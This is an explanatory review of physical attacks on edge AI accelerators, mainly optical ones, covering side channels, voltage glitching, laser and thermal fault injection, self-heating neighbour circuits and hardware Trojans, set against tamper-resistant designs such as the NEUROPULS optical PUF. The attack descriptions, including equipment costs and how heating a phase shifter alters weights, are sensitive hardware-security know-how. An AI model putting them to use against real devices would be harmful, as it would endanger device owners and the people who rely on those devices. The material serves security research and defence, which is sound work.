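# Physical Attacks on AI Accelerators at the Edge, and Whether Optical Hardware Is More Exposed

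## Edge AI accelerators, physical attacks and computing with light

An AI accelerator is a chip built to run the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying matrices by vectors. The largest accelerators are in data centres. Smaller ones are in phones, cameras, vehicles, factory machines and local servers, which engineers call "the edge" because the computing happens near its users. An attacker may be able to stand next to an edge device, buy one or take one apart, and so can attempt a physical attack, which means measuring or disturbing the hardware to extract a secret or make the chip compute a wrong result.

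A few companies and many university groups build accelerators that do part of the arithmetic with light. Researchers disagree about whether these optical (or photonic) accelerators would be easier to tamper with at the edge than electronic ones. Much of the disagreement is about which parts of the machine are optical.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers, lists privacy, quick responses and savings in bandwidth as reasons for running a model at the edge. These reasons have little to do with optics. Developers train the model elsewhere, often on a large server, and compress it. The device then only runs it, a step known as inference. Examples range from language models inside a web browser to vehicle systems that detect pedestrians or count passengers. The review lists a narrower attack surface, limited to the device itself, as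 an advantage of local inference. This helps against an attacker on the network, but a physical attacker has the device within reach.

### What the chip computes, and what it holds

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a table of learned numbers W (the weights) to produce a new list y = Wx. Each entry of y is a weighted sum of the entries of x. For example, if W has the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), an input of (1, 0) gives an output of (0.75, 0.25). The network then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and passes the result to the next layer.

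Real layers are bigger. One with 512 inputs and 1,024 outputs needs 524,288 multiplications for every input vector. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) note in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* that the vast majority of modern inference relies on this operation, for both images and text. In most layers, W stays fixed after training. The exception is attention, the step in which a transformer (the design behind today's language models) compares the parts of its input with one another. In this step the chip multiplies two matrices it has just computed, which is awkward for some optical designs.

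The weights are often the most valuable thing on the device. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that a company may have used a proprietary data set and a great deal of computing to train them, and a thief who copies them gets a working model without that expense. The user's inputs, such as medical measurements, can also be private. The correctness of the outputs needs protection too, because small changes to the inputs or weights, or errors during the computation, can alter a network's predictions dramatically. Lee and colleagues also include availability, since a stalled accelerator in a self-driving car is dangerous even if it leaks nothing.

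Devices also hold cryptographic keys, which they may use to decrypt stored weights or to check that their software is genuine. An attacker who obtains the key to the weights no longer needs to measure the accelerator.

Large models do not fit on the accelerator, so the device keeps their weights in a separate memory chip and moves them across a bus, the set of wires between the two. DRAM, the usual type of memory, retains its contents for a while after the power goes off, and attackers have exploited this by moving the memory to their own machine. Someone who can probe the bus can also read or change the data crossing it. Lee and colleagues observe that stacking memory and processor in a single package removes the exposed bus, which is one reason packaging matters as much to security as the type of arithmetic does.

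### Degrees of access, and two ways to use them

Three degrees of physical access matter for an edge device such as a camera on a garden wall: proximity, possession and opening. A passer-by can get within a metre or two of the camera. A thief can take it home, run it for weeks, choose its inputs and connect instruments to its power supply. With the right tools, the thief can also remove the case to expose the circuit board and, with more work, remove the protective package around the chips to expose the chip surface, including any optical parts.

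*Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks* (2016) distinguishes local, vicinity and remote attackers, and *A Survey of Side-Channel Attacks in Context of Cache* (2023) uses nearly the same division. Both of these earlier classifications put everyone holding the device into one class. For accelerators it helps to split that class, since some attacks need only a cable and others need bare silicon. Remote attackers can sometimes take physical measurements too, through a power-monitoring feature in software, but they do not depend on the device being at the edge.

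A side channel is a physical by-product of computing that reveals what a machine is computing. Similarly, a week of low readings on a house's electricity meter can reveal that the family is on holiday. The *side channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers execution time, memory use, and variations in power consumption and electromagnetic emissions. Ordinary chips have a power side channel because the current a circuit draws depends on how many of its transistors switch, which depends on the data. An attacker records the current while the device runs. Each recording is called a trace, and an attack may need many traces.

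In fault injection, the attacker disturbs the chip so that it computes something wrong. Such faults can also happen by accident. *SoK*, an introduction for beginners by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), recounts a case in which a cosmic ray caused a voting system to count 4,096 extra votes. That number is 2 to the power of 12, which is consistent with a single bit flipping from 0 to 1 in a binary counter. To cause a fault deliberately, an attacker might briefly drop the supply voltage or insert an extra clock pulse, so that the chip stores its answer before part of the circuit has finished. People have used such glitches to modify the Nintendo Switch games console and to break into a Starlink satellite terminal.

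The methods differ in the access they require. Voltage glitching requires a connection to the power supply, so the attacker must have possession of the device. Electromagnetic attacks use a coil held close to the chip and require no changes to the board. Precise laser attacks on ordinary chips generally require opening the package, which Liu, Wang and colleagues describe as expensive and labour-intensive. They estimate that equipment costs $50 to $600 for glitching, $4,000 to more than $10,000 for electromagnetic pulses, and $500 to more than $50,000 for lasers. However, a laser can flip a chosen bit, whereas a voltage glitch affects the whole chip at once.

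### How light multiplies

In an optical accelerator, light travels through waveguides, narrow strips on a chip that confine it much as a wire confines current. Light in a silicon waveguide moves at 0.3 to 0.5 times its speed in a vacuum, comparable to a signal in a well-designed electrical line, so Zhu and colleagues call it a misconception that these machines are fast because light is fast. Optical accelerators have other advantages. Delay in a waveguide grows only in proportion to its length, whereas in a long, dense electrical wire it grows faster than that. Many wavelengths can share one waveguide. The multiplication happens as the light passes through, without transistors switching for each product.

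A digital-to-analog converter turns each digital input into a voltage, which drives a modulator that sets the amplitude of a beam of light (the height of its wave). The beams pass through a network of optical elements whose settings represent W. Photodetectors then turn the light into current, an analog-to-digital converter turns the current back into digital numbers, and a digital chip does the remaining computation.

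The standard optical element is the Mach-Zehnder interferometer, or MZI. It has two inputs, two outputs and two arms between them. A coupler splits incoming light equally between the arms, a phase shifter delays the light in one arm by an angle θ, and a second coupler recombines the two. The waves reinforce each other where they arrive in step and cancel where they arrive out of step.

The rule for how much light leaves by each output follows in a few lines. Send light of amplitude 1 into the upper input. The first coupler puts 1/√2 into each arm, with the half that crosses over a quarter of a wave out of step, which the mathematics records as a factor i. The phase shifter multiplies the upper arm by e^(iθ). After the second coupler has mixed the arms in the same way, the amplitude at the upper output is (e^(iθ) − 1)/2. Power is the square of the size of the amplitude, so

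output share = sin²(θ/2).

The lower output receives the remainder, cos²(θ/2). If a designer wants a share of 0.25 at the upper output, sin(θ/2) has to be 0.5, so θ/2 is 30° and θ is 60°. Since power is the square of amplitude, a quarter of the power means half of the amplitude, so this MZI multiplies the input amplitude by 0.5 when set to 60°.

Rahbardar Mojaver, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing the programming challenges of practical interferometric mesh based optical processors*, use the same rule to calibrate chips. They send light into one input, sweep the voltage on the phase shifter and measure the output. The darkest point marks θ = 0 and the brightest marks θ = 180°. Calibration is necessary because manufacturing variations make phase shifters of the same design respond differently to the same voltage. A second phase shifter, φ, sets the phase of the output light. With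 both angles adjustable, one MZI can perform any lossless mixing of two beams.

### From two beams to any matrix

Lossless mixing is not enough by itself. It can only carry out what mathematicians call a unitary transformation, one that preserves the total power of the light, and the weight matrix of a trained network is hardly ever unitary. The way round this is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as

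W = U S V∗,

where U and V are unitary and S has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The star means swapping rows with columns and taking complex conjugates.

Such a factorisation always exists, and we prove it here for a square W. The matrix W∗W equals its own starred version, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …, each of length one. Each eigenvalue is the squared length of Wvᵢ, so it cannot be negative and we can write it as sᵢ². Where sᵢ is not zero, we define uᵢ = Wvᵢ/sᵢ. These vectors have length one, and they are perpendicular because the inner product of uᵢ and uⱼ is vᵢ∗W∗Wvⱼ/(sᵢsⱼ), which is zero when i and j differ. Where sᵢ is zero, we can choose any unit vectors that complete the perpendicular set. Then Wvᵢ = sᵢuᵢ for every i. With the vectors as columns of V and U, these equations become WV = US. Multiplying both sides on the right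 by V∗ gives W = USV∗.

For the earlier matrix with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), V∗ and U are the same operation, which takes the sum and the difference of the two beams and divides each by √2. One MZI with θ = 90° does this. S multiplies the first beam by 1 and the second by 0.5, which the 60° MZI above does once the φ settings have brought the two beams back into step. An input of (1, 0) becomes (0.707, 0.707) after V∗, (0.707, 0.354) after S, and (0.75, 0.25) after U, the same result as ordinary multiplication.

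For more than two beams, U and V∗ need a mesh of MZIs, each joining two neighbouring channels. *An Optimal Design for Universal Multiport Interferometers* (Clements, Humphreys and colleagues, 2016) proved that a compact rectangular mesh suffices for any unitary matrix. The method starts with the target matrix and turns selected entries to zero one at a time. To remove the bottom-left entry, for example, an MZI on channels 1 and 2 mixes it with its neighbour. The angle φ can align the phases of the two entries, and θ can set their proportions so that they cancel exactly. (The θ in that paper is half the θ used here.) The method continues along successive diagonals, in an order that never disturbs a zero already made.

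Once every entry on one side of the main diagonal is zero, the matrix is triangular. A triangular unitary matrix must also be diagonal, because one of its columns has a single non-zero entry of size one, so every other entry in that row must be zero. The same reasoning then applies to the next column. The remaining diagonal entries are phase shifts. Reversing the steps gives the original matrix as a chain of MZIs. N channels need N(N−1)/2 MZIs, so five channels need ten. *Commentary on the decomposition of universal multiport interferometers* (Cilluffo, 2024) works through the procedure with actual numbers for readers who want to program it.

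A 64 × 64 matrix therefore takes 2,016 MZIs for U, another 2,016 for V∗, and 64 elements for S. Passive optics can dim light but not amplify it, so no entry of S may exceed 1, as *Universal low-depth two-unitary design of programmable photonic circuits* (2025) notes. Designers scale W down to fit and correct for the scaling factor afterwards. Designs from 2026, including *Programmable recirculating bricks mesh architecture for photonic neural networks* (2026), still rely on this factorisation.

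The phase settings encode the weights, so an attacker who knew every θ, every φ and the scaling factor could multiply the pieces together and recover W. Anything that shifts a phase, such as heat, changes the matrix.

### An early chip, and the limits of meshes

The arrangement has existed in hardware for about a decade. Shen, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Coherent Nanophotonic Circuits*, used a chip with 56 MZIs and 213 phase-shifting elements to recognise spoken vowels. They had 360 samples of four vowels spoken by 90 people, and used half for training. They trained the network on a conventional computer, then set 48 phases on the chip to match. The chip classified 138 of 180 test samples correctly (76.7%), compared with 91.7% in simulation. The paper describes a "fully-optical" network, but in the experiment the nonlinear step between layers was electronic. Detectors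 measured the light, and the team injected the corresponding signals into the next stage.

Meshes lose light at every stage, which limits their size. Jahannia, Amirany and Dalir (2026), in *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators*, put the loss at 0.2 to 0.5 decibels per MZI stage and use small 4 × 4 units tiled together. That size looks like a cautious choice, since *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) mentions a 64 × 64 MZI mesh from the American company Lightmatter. But even a 64 × 64 mesh is small compared with a real layer. Nishida, Midoh and colleagues (2024), in *SecONN*, explain that a chip must use its mesh repeatedly, RC/N² times for a matrix of R rows and C columns on an N × N mesh. The layer with 512 inputs and 1,024 outputs would take 128 rounds at 64 × 64, and each round needs new weights loaded into the mesh.

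Attention makes this problem worse because its matrices change constantly, and new phases would have to be calculated each time. According to Zhu and colleagues, computing the decomposition of a 12 × 12 matrix can take about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, far longer than light takes to cross the mesh. They conclude that MZI meshes are fundamentally unsuited to attention. Other optical designs avoid the problem by using fast modulators for both matrices.

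### Microrings

The main alternative to the MZI is the microring resonator, a tiny loop of waveguide beside a straight one. Light couples into the loop when a whole number of its wavelengths fits around it, and leaves through a separate output called the drop port. Other wavelengths pass by. Göhring de Magalhães, Nicolescu and Nikdast (2023), in *Integrated Photonic AI Accelerators Under Hardware Security Attacks*, call these states "on" and "off" resonance. A voltage or a small heater shifts the resonance, and a setting between the two states lets through a chosen fraction of the light, which serves as a weight. In a typical layout, each input has its own wavelength, each ring weights one wavelength, and a photodetector adds up the light that arrives. This approach needs no decomposition, and rings take up far less space than MZIs, but they are very sensitive to temperature. Because the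 design works with light intensity, which cannot be negative, signed weights and inputs also require extra hardware or extra passes.

### Why the answers are approximate

A digital circuit only has to distinguish a 0 from a 1, so it can tolerate small disturbances at each step. In an analog circuit, optical or electrical, the signal level represents the number, so any disturbance changes it. For example, the MZI set to θ = 60° should pass 25% of the power, but it passes 29% or 30% if its phase is off by about 6°. Shen and colleagues traced their chip's errors to imprecise phase settings, photodetector noise and heat spreading between phase shifters.

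More recent machines have the same problem. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes an optical processor with nine inputs and three outputs that fits into a standard equipment rack. The average error of a single multiplication was about 19%. Averaging four repeated measurements reduced it to 11%, roughly the halving expected for random noise. Further averaging could not reduce the error below about 3%, mostly because the weights were set imperfectly. With averaging, the machine recognised 98.1% of handwritten digits in a standard test, but only 72.0% of the pictures in a harder one.

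Neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic better than most software does, which is why people build analog accelerators. But greater precision takes more power. In the model that Zhu and colleagues use, a converter's power doubles with every additional bit, which they call a "precision wall". Digital chips easily reach 32 bits. By comparison, *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, by Liu, Hua and colleagues at the optical-computing company Lightelligence (2026), reports an average accuracy of 7.61 bits, or about 195 distinguishable levels, for the company's 64 × 64 processor, PACE.

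### The electronics around the optics

Light is hard to hold in place, so it makes a poor memory. Jahannia and colleagues write that all persistent storage must currently reside in electronics, so data must be converted whenever it moves to the optical units. Phase-change materials, which hold an optical setting without power, are a partial exception, but designers still struggle to make them switch often and precisely enough. Control is also electronic. Göhring de Magalhães and colleagues describe a controller that connects to each optical element and applies the voltages that set the phases. *LightMat-HP* (2026) reports that most practical systems use light for matrix multiplication and leave logic, nonlinear functions, memory access and timing to electronics.

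In Meyer and colleagues' machine, light performs 97.5% to 99% of the network's arithmetic, depending on the model, but every weight reaches the optical chip as a voltage from a converter elsewhere in the rack. A full update of the weights takes 62 milliseconds. Converters and amplifiers use most of the energy.

Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes a processor with six chips in one package, containing 50 billion transistors and one million photonic components. It uses conventional electronics for control and memory. Dedicated circuits stabilise each optical component, and an amplifier boosts the analog result before conversion to preserve small differences. The inputs travel as light, but according to Zhu and colleagues the design applies its weights electrically, at the photodetectors, so an attacker would not find the weights stored in the optics.

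## The case that optical accelerators are more exposed

The most developed argument that optical accelerators are more exposed at the edge comes from a group at the University of Osaka and Kyushu University. Nishida and colleagues first made it in *SecONN* in November 2024, with an attacker who heats the chip. Nishida, Midoh and colleagues (2026), in *PrometheusFree*, revised it for an attacker with a laser, and Alex Orailoglu of the University of California, San Diego joined them as a co-author. In its strongest form the argument has six premises:

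1. Companies already sell optical accelerators, which will reach edge servers and mobile devices.
2. Attackers can touch the hardware in those places.
3. Optical elements are orders of magnitude larger than transistors, so an attacker can single one out.
4. A small, local change of phase alters the result.
5. A temperature sensor misses heating that is so local.
6. The error-correcting formats and fault sensors made for digital chips do not transfer to analog optics.

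If all six hold, an optical accelerator in a roadside cabinet is easier to tamper with than an electronic one in the same cabinet.

### Premises 1 and 2: reaching the device

Optical accelerators are on sale, but the part of Premise 1 about their move into edge servers and phones is a prediction. The rack-mounted machine that Meyer and colleagues built would have to become much smaller first.

Premise 2 is a safe assumption about attackers for any device sold to the public. However, an attacker who can touch the device can't necessarily reach its optics, and a laser attack will usually require opening the package. The premise is also equally true of electronic accelerators at the edge, so it can't show that optical ones are more exposed.

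### Premise 3: size

Measured dimensions of real components support premise 3, which is correct for the usual designs. *The Unlikely Hero* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a footprint of about 40 by 200 micrometres for photonic hardware, or 8,000 square micrometres. A modern digital chip can fit roughly 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, so about 800,000 would fit in the photonic footprint.

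A laser can only focus to a spot about one micrometre across, which covers around 80 transistors on the digital chip. Hitting several circuits at once makes the attack less precise and easier for built-in sensors to detect. On the optical chip, the spot fits easily inside a single element, so the attacker can presumably also use cheaper equipment.

Some optical designs don't have large elements, though. *Inverse-designed nanophotonic neural network accelerators for ultra-compact optical computing* (2025) describes two fabricated accelerators that measure 20 by 20 and 30 by 20 micrometres. One recognises handwritten digits and the other sorts medical images. Each whole accelerator is smaller than the single footprint that Lu and colleagues give. In inverse design, an algorithm starts from the desired output and searches for a silicon pattern that produces it, here with details as fine as 80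 nanometres. The whole pattern does the computing, so the weights don't have separate elements. An attacker could still heat the whole device, but would have trouble choosing which weight to change.

### Premise 4: small changes of phase

Heat changes phase because warm silicon slows light slightly more than cool silicon does. The refractive index of silicon rises by about 0.00019 per °C. If an attacker warms a length L of waveguide by ΔT, light of wavelength λ picks up an

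extra phase = 360° × L × 0.00019 × ΔT / λ.

At the common wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, each 1 °C of warming shifts the phase of light in a 100-micrometre MZI arm by about 4.4°. Warming one arm by 7 °C therefore adds about 30°.

In the earlier two-beam example, whose matrix has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), one MZI set to 60° halves the amplitude of one beam. If heating adds 30° to that setting, the MZI passes 0.71 of the amplitude instead of 0.5, and its light comes out 15° out of step with the other beam. An input of (1, 0) then gives outputs of size 0.85 and 0.18 instead of 0.75 and 0.25, and an input of (0, 1) gives the same sizes in reverse order. Heating one phase shifter therefore changes all four entries of the matrix, whereas flipping one bit of a stored digital weight changes one entry.

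Measurements support this premise for the light itself. The Osaka group made some of these measurements on a real chip for *SecONN*. *Resistance Evaluation of Photonic Cryptographic Circuits against Laser Fault Injection Attacks* (Hasegawa, Nishida and colleagues, 2026), written with researchers from the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, then showed that a laser beam from outside the chip can modulate an MZI.

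The evidence that a wrong phase can lead to a wrong answer comes from simulation. *Simulation of Physical Attack Resilience in Optical Neural Networks* (Shiomi, 2026) describes a simulator that the group built on SQUID, a supercomputer at Osaka. In the simulations, laser faults at random places in the optical circuit made the network misclassify inputs.

The weakest part of premise 4 is the word "small". Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so a slightly wrong matrix will often lead to the same final answer, and the simulations in *SecONN* injected large phase shifts. The damage from one optical fault is also limited, because a passive MZI cannot emit more light than it receives. In contrast, a flipped exponent bit in a digital floating-point number can multiply a weight by an enormous factor.

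### Premises 5 and 6: noticing the attack

An MZI responds to the difference in delay between its two arms. If the whole chip warms evenly, both arms of a balanced MZI delay the light equally and the output hardly changes. The attacker has to warm one arm more than the other, over a tiny area. If 7 °C of warming stayed within a patch of 40 by 200 micrometres, the average temperature of a chip 5 millimetres on a side would rise by about 0.002 °C. A designer can't simply set a temperature alarm low enough to detect this, because the phase shifters often contain heaters and normal use also warms parts of the chip.

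Premise 5 is thus an inference from the physics of heat, with some indirect support from a quantum-optics experiment. In *On-chip quantum interference with heralded photons from two independent micro-ring resonator sources* (2017), a controller kept the chip's temperature stable to better than 0.01 °C, but this was not enough to keep the optics stable. The team also had to measure and correct the effect of one heater, running at up to 60 milliwatts, on microrings 200 to 350 micrometres away.

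The same measurement also counts against Premise 5, because heat that reaches a ring 350 micrometres away can reach a sensor there too. The premise seems right for a chip with one or two temperature sensors but doubtful for one with a dense grid of them. It is also weaker for microrings, which have no second arm to cancel a uniform temperature change. The resonances of the rings in that experiment shifted by about 0.07 nanometres per °C, so an attacker could disturb similar rings by warming the whole chip, which an ordinary sensor would detect.

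Premise 6 is an argument about design. Error-correcting formats add check bits to a digital number so that a flipped bit can be detected. An analog signal has no check bits, and a beam with the wrong amplitude still represents a valid number. Some sensors on digital chips detect the stray current that a laser pulse causes in the silicon beneath the transistors, but gently heating a waveguide need not cause any such current, so these sensors could miss it.

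But the weights are still digital while they are in memory, and Lu and colleagues adapted digital methods to protect them there. They store the most vulnerable weights in a unary format, where the value is the number of 1s, so a single flipped bit changes the weight by the smallest possible step. An 8-bit number would need 255 bits in this format, about 32 times the memory, so they shorten the code and use it only for the weights that matter most. They also attach a 2-bit checksum to each group of weights. Neither method helps if someone heats the phase shifter after the weight has been converted to a phase. Nishida and colleagues also devised a checksum for the optical part, so premise 6 holds for protections that designers already had, but a purpose-built one may still work.

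### What the conclusion depends on

The conclusion depends on premise 4, because this kind of attack can't work if a local phase change doesn't change the result. It also depends on premises 1 and 2, at least as a claim about the edge. Without the forecast in premise 1, the conclusion is only that optical accelerators would be more exposed if someone installed them at the edge.

Attackers can inject faults into electronic accelerators too, so the case that optical accelerators are more exposed also needs at least one of premises 3 and 6, that optical elements are easier to hit or that attacks on them are harder to detect. Premise 5 matters least, because even with better temperature sensors, attackers would still have large targets with few inherited protections.

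Randomly placed faults were enough to cause errors in Shiomi's simulation, so an attacker who only wants to cause errors does not need to target a particular element. Precise aim matters more to an attacker who wants a specific wrong answer, such as a camera that fails to recognise one person but otherwise works normally. That attack is harder, and random faults are poor evidence that it is feasible.

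### The interfaces between optics and electronics

Göhring de Magalhães and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, arguing that systems combining two technologies are more susceptible to attack because data has to cross between them and an attacker can interfere at each crossing. An attacker who takes over the electronic controller that sets the phases can also change the weights without using a laser.

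One possible attack uses a neighbouring circuit that heats itself on purpose. Chip designers often buy ready-made circuit blocks and place them beside their own. A malicious block, or a legitimate one running infected software, could perform enough heavy arithmetic to heat nearby optical elements and shift their phases. *DOCTOR* (2024) makes this more plausible for compact microring designs, where the rings usually sit too close together to avoid all thermal interference. *Thermo-Attack Resiliency*, by Hasanzadeh, Abdollahi and colleagues, applied deliberate heating to optical networks that carry data between the processors on a chip, and evaluated effects including lost packets, data errors and complete deadlock. Because those networks route data rather than multiply matrices, the results are better evidence for the heating mechanism than for any particular effect on an AI model.

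The self-heating attack needs no physical access, so if the attacker can run software on the neighbouring block, it could work as well in a guarded data centre as on an edge device mounted on a lamp post. It therefore makes optical accelerators more exposed in general but adds little to the case about the edge. The attack also depends on the layout, since an optical chip farther from the processor would receive less of its heat.

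Attackers can also use hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits added during design or manufacture. As with self-heating, the attacker does the decisive work before the device reaches the edge. *SerIOS* (Göhring de Magalhães, Nicolescu and Nikdast, 2023) considers a malicious engineer or a compromised factory that alters the chip's layout to add a Trojan, which can stay idle until something triggers it. Trojans in electronic chips act on circuit blocks and electrical paths, while optical Trojans disturb the interfaces and the light, so the same group expects most existing countermeasures to fail against them. *SafeLight* (Afifi, Thakkar and Pasricha, 2024) extended this concern to accelerators built from microrings. In its analysis, Trojans that reached only a tenth of the rings caused accuracy losses ranging from modest to severe.

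The evidence for the interface argument comes from simulations. Göhring de Magalhães and colleagues modelled several optical circuits in commercial software and compared their outputs with and without attacks. In a flooding attack, for example, a compromised block injects noise into the signals. In a black-hole attack, the signals go to a dead end. Both attacks changed the power and phase of the light at the outputs.

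For the effect on a neural network, they cite earlier work that found accuracy losses of up to 70% from manufacturing variations and ordinary temperature changes, with no attacker involved. An attacker could cause larger losses by choosing where to interfere, or smaller ones if only a few elements were within reach. They also cite a result in which warming an accelerator from 25 °C to 50 °C reduced its accuracy by only 5%, so a neighbouring circuit that merely warms the whole chip may have little effect.

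### Corrupted results and stolen secrets

All six premises are about making the accelerator compute a wrong result. An attacker could make a camera misread every face without learning any of the accelerator's weights. *SerIOS* lists data leakage among the possible effects of an attack on optical hardware, but its worked examples are of altered phases and redirected light. To show that secrets are more exposed, someone would have to identify a signal that depends on the weights or inputs and explain how an attacker could measure it.

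Faults can sometimes reveal secrets. The standard example is in cryptography, where an attacker disturbs a cipher while it runs, compares the faulty output with the correct one, and rules out every key that could not have produced both. Hasegawa and colleagues designed an attack of this sort for optical cipher circuits and, after their laser measurements, simulated it on PRESENT, a lightweight cipher. The simulated attack left about as many keys to try as conventional attacks leave on ordinary electronic circuits.

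The method doesn't carry over directly to a neural network. A cipher key is a short, exact string of bits, and the cipher's substitution tables are public, so each faulty output eliminates many candidate keys. A network can have hundreds of thousands of weights, all approximate numbers, and the noise in an analog computation makes a faulty output harder to distinguish from a correct one.

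## The case that they are not: confined light, weaker electronics and guarded sites

Sceptics argue that light is hard to tap, that attackers would target the electronics instead, and that optical machines sit in guarded rooms. A reader can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others. They also conflict in places, because some people who say light is hard to tap are designing optical machines for use outside guarded rooms.

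### Light that stays in its channel

NEUROPULS, a European Union research project that began in January 2023, is developing an optical accelerator for edge devices. *Security layers and related services within the Horizon Europe NEUROPULS project* (Pavanello, Marchand and colleagues, 2023) argues that light leaks only a few hundred nanometres out of a waveguide and that the project's optical security circuits emit no radio signal. Attackers have picked up radio signals from comparable electronic circuits, for example through the silicon underneath, and used them to predict how the circuits would behave.

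The figure of a few hundred nanometres is plausible. Light in a silicon waveguide reflects off the boundary with the surrounding glass, but a weak field extends into the glass and fades exponentially. Its amplitude falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) over a distance

d = λ / (2π√(n² − g²)),

where n is the effective refractive index of the guided light and g is the index of the glass. Typical values are n = 2.4 and g = 1.44, so at a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres d is about 0.13 micrometres. Power is the square of amplitude and fades twice as fast. Half a micrometre from the waveguide it is down to about 0.04% of its value at the boundary, and at one micrometre it is less than a millionth.

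To sample this field, an attacker would have to open the package and remove most of the glass above the waveguide. Even so, the formula describes a straight, smooth waveguide, and bends and rough walls scatter some light much farther. The currents that drive the modulators and phase shifters can also still emit radio signals.

The same short-range field could help detect tampering. Hasan and ElKabbash (2026), in *Goos-Hänchen-Shift Photonic Sensor*, propose a sensor inside the chip package that bounces a beam of light off a boundary. The reflected beam comes out slightly to one side of where simple geometry would put it, because its field reaches a little way into the material beyond. If an attacker drills into or thins that material, the reflected beam moves.

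### The NEUROPULS fingerprint

Devices usually keep secret keys in permanent memory, where an attacker may find them. NEUROPULS plans to generate keys on demand with a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose response depends on random manufacturing differences. Its main PUF is optical and sits on the same chip as the accelerator.

A separate electronic control chip sends a string of bits, the challenge, to a modulator that imprints it on laser light. The light enters a fixed network of optical elements, which splits it into many paths, changes its phase and mixes it again. Resonant elements such as microrings can hold the light long enough for earlier bits to interfere with later ones. Photodiodes measure the output, and the control chip converts the measurements into another string of bits, the response. No two chips have exactly the same waveguides, so each gives its own response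 to the same challenge. The optical signal lasts less than 100 nanoseconds, which leaves an attacker little time to capture it.

The device uses these responses to prove its identity to a remote computer, the verifier. At the factory the two share one secret response, r₁. A session then runs as follows:

1. The device feeds r₁ into a random-number generator that the verifier also has, and obtains a new challenge, c₂.
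2. The device runs c₂ through its PUF and obtains a new response, r₂.
3. It compares r₂ with r₁ bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, and sends the result. If r₁ is 1011 and r₂ is 0110, it sends 1101. It adds an authentication code that only someone with r₁ could compute.
4. The verifier checks the code and reverses the comparison to recover r₂.
5. The verifier sends back a code computed with r₂, which proves its own identity. Both sides then replace r₁ with r₂.

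The verifier stores only one secret per device, and nobody sends a response in readable form. But an attacker who learns one secret, r₁, and records every later message can work out r₂, r₃ and so on. Pavanello and colleagues also consider a more demanding key-exchange protocol, under which recording the messages should not be enough to do this.

The device can include a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of its memory in the message so that the verifier notices altered software. In a stricter check, the device hashes all of its memory piece by piece, in a random order set by a timestamp and the first PUF response. Each hash also depends on a new PUF response and on the previous hash, and a time limit prevents malicious software from moving around in memory to avoid being hashed. The verifier needs an accurate model of the PUF for this stricter check, but if the maker can model the PUF, an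 attacker may be able to as well.

The design also binds the optical chip to its control chip. The control chip has its own electronic PUF, and the wires, amplifiers and converters between the chips alter the optical response, so the combined response is specific to one pair of chips in one package. If a thief swapped the control chip for one that recorded every weight, the combined response would change and the verifier would reject the device.

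The weights arrive encrypted, and the hardware decrypts them as it loads them into the accelerator. The software never handles them in readable form, and the hardware leaves no readable copy in memory. The device also encrypts its inputs and outputs, and *NEUROPULS* (2023), the project's overview, describes signing the outputs as well.

Pavanello and colleagues concede that an attacker could still take measurements where the optical chip meets the control chip. In their prototype, signals pass between the two chips as currents in fine wires. They argue that these signals are fast and analog, so capturing them would require very expensive equipment. They add that building the optics and electronics as one chip would make this point of attack useless. A single chip would remove the exposed wires, but its transistors would still draw current.

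These are mostly plans. *Security layers for neuromorphic photonic accelerators* (Warrender, 2025), written with the project's coordinator, Fabio Pavanello, lists problems that remained two and a half years into the project. The PUF must share a chip with the accelerator without slowing it down, work despite noise and changes in its surroundings, and resist machine-learning attacks. Most optical circuits are linear, which means that doubling the input field doubles the output field. A table of numbers describes such a circuit completely, so an attacker who collects enough challenges and responses can estimate the table and predict the remaining responses.

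There is better experimental evidence that an accelerator can serve as its own PUF. Sarantoglou, Da Ros and colleagues (2025), in *Reconfigurable Integrated Photonic Chips as Dual-Purpose Neuromorphic Accelerators and Physical Unclonable Functions*, used a commercial chip with a mesh of MZIs to clean up a signal that 25 kilometres of optical fibre had distorted. The chip filtered the light, and a small digital stage learned weights to correct the remaining distortion. Random phase offsets in the MZIs affected which weights it learned, so the team could turn the weights into a 256-bit key.

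A verifier accepts such a key if it differs from the expected one in few enough bits. A strict limit on differing bits makes the verifier reject genuine devices with noisy measurements, and a loose one makes it accept impostors. At the limit where both errors were equally likely, one configuration had an error rate of 2 in 10 million, which meets the team's benchmark for adequate performance (1 in a million) but not for excellent performance (1 in a billion).

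But all the keys came from different settings of a single chip, so the experiment only indirectly supports the claim that two chips would differ. It also needed a laboratory bench, because only about 1 part in 180 of the light got through the chip, and the team used two optical amplifiers and a fast oscilloscope and averaged five recordings. The key comes from ordinary digital weights, which, unlike the random offsets, are not hard to copy.

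### Optical logic that hides its data

Work on tamper-resistant optical logic is older than NEUROPULS. In 2007 Makoto Naruse and colleagues proposed carrying signals by passing energy between neighbouring nanoscale structures. Any signal that travels one way must lose some energy as heat. Kish and Peper (2011) explain in *Information Networks Secured by the Laws of Physics* that an ordinary circuit loses this energy in wires and components large enough for an attacker to measure, whereas the optical version loses it at the scale of nanometres. They add that researchers had demonstrated this only in nanoscale devices.

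The idea gives little support to today's optical accelerators, which work differently. *Optical security based on near-field processes at the nanoscale* (Naruse, Tate and Ohtsu, 2012) contrasts these short-range interactions with propagating light, the kind that runs through a mesh of MZIs.

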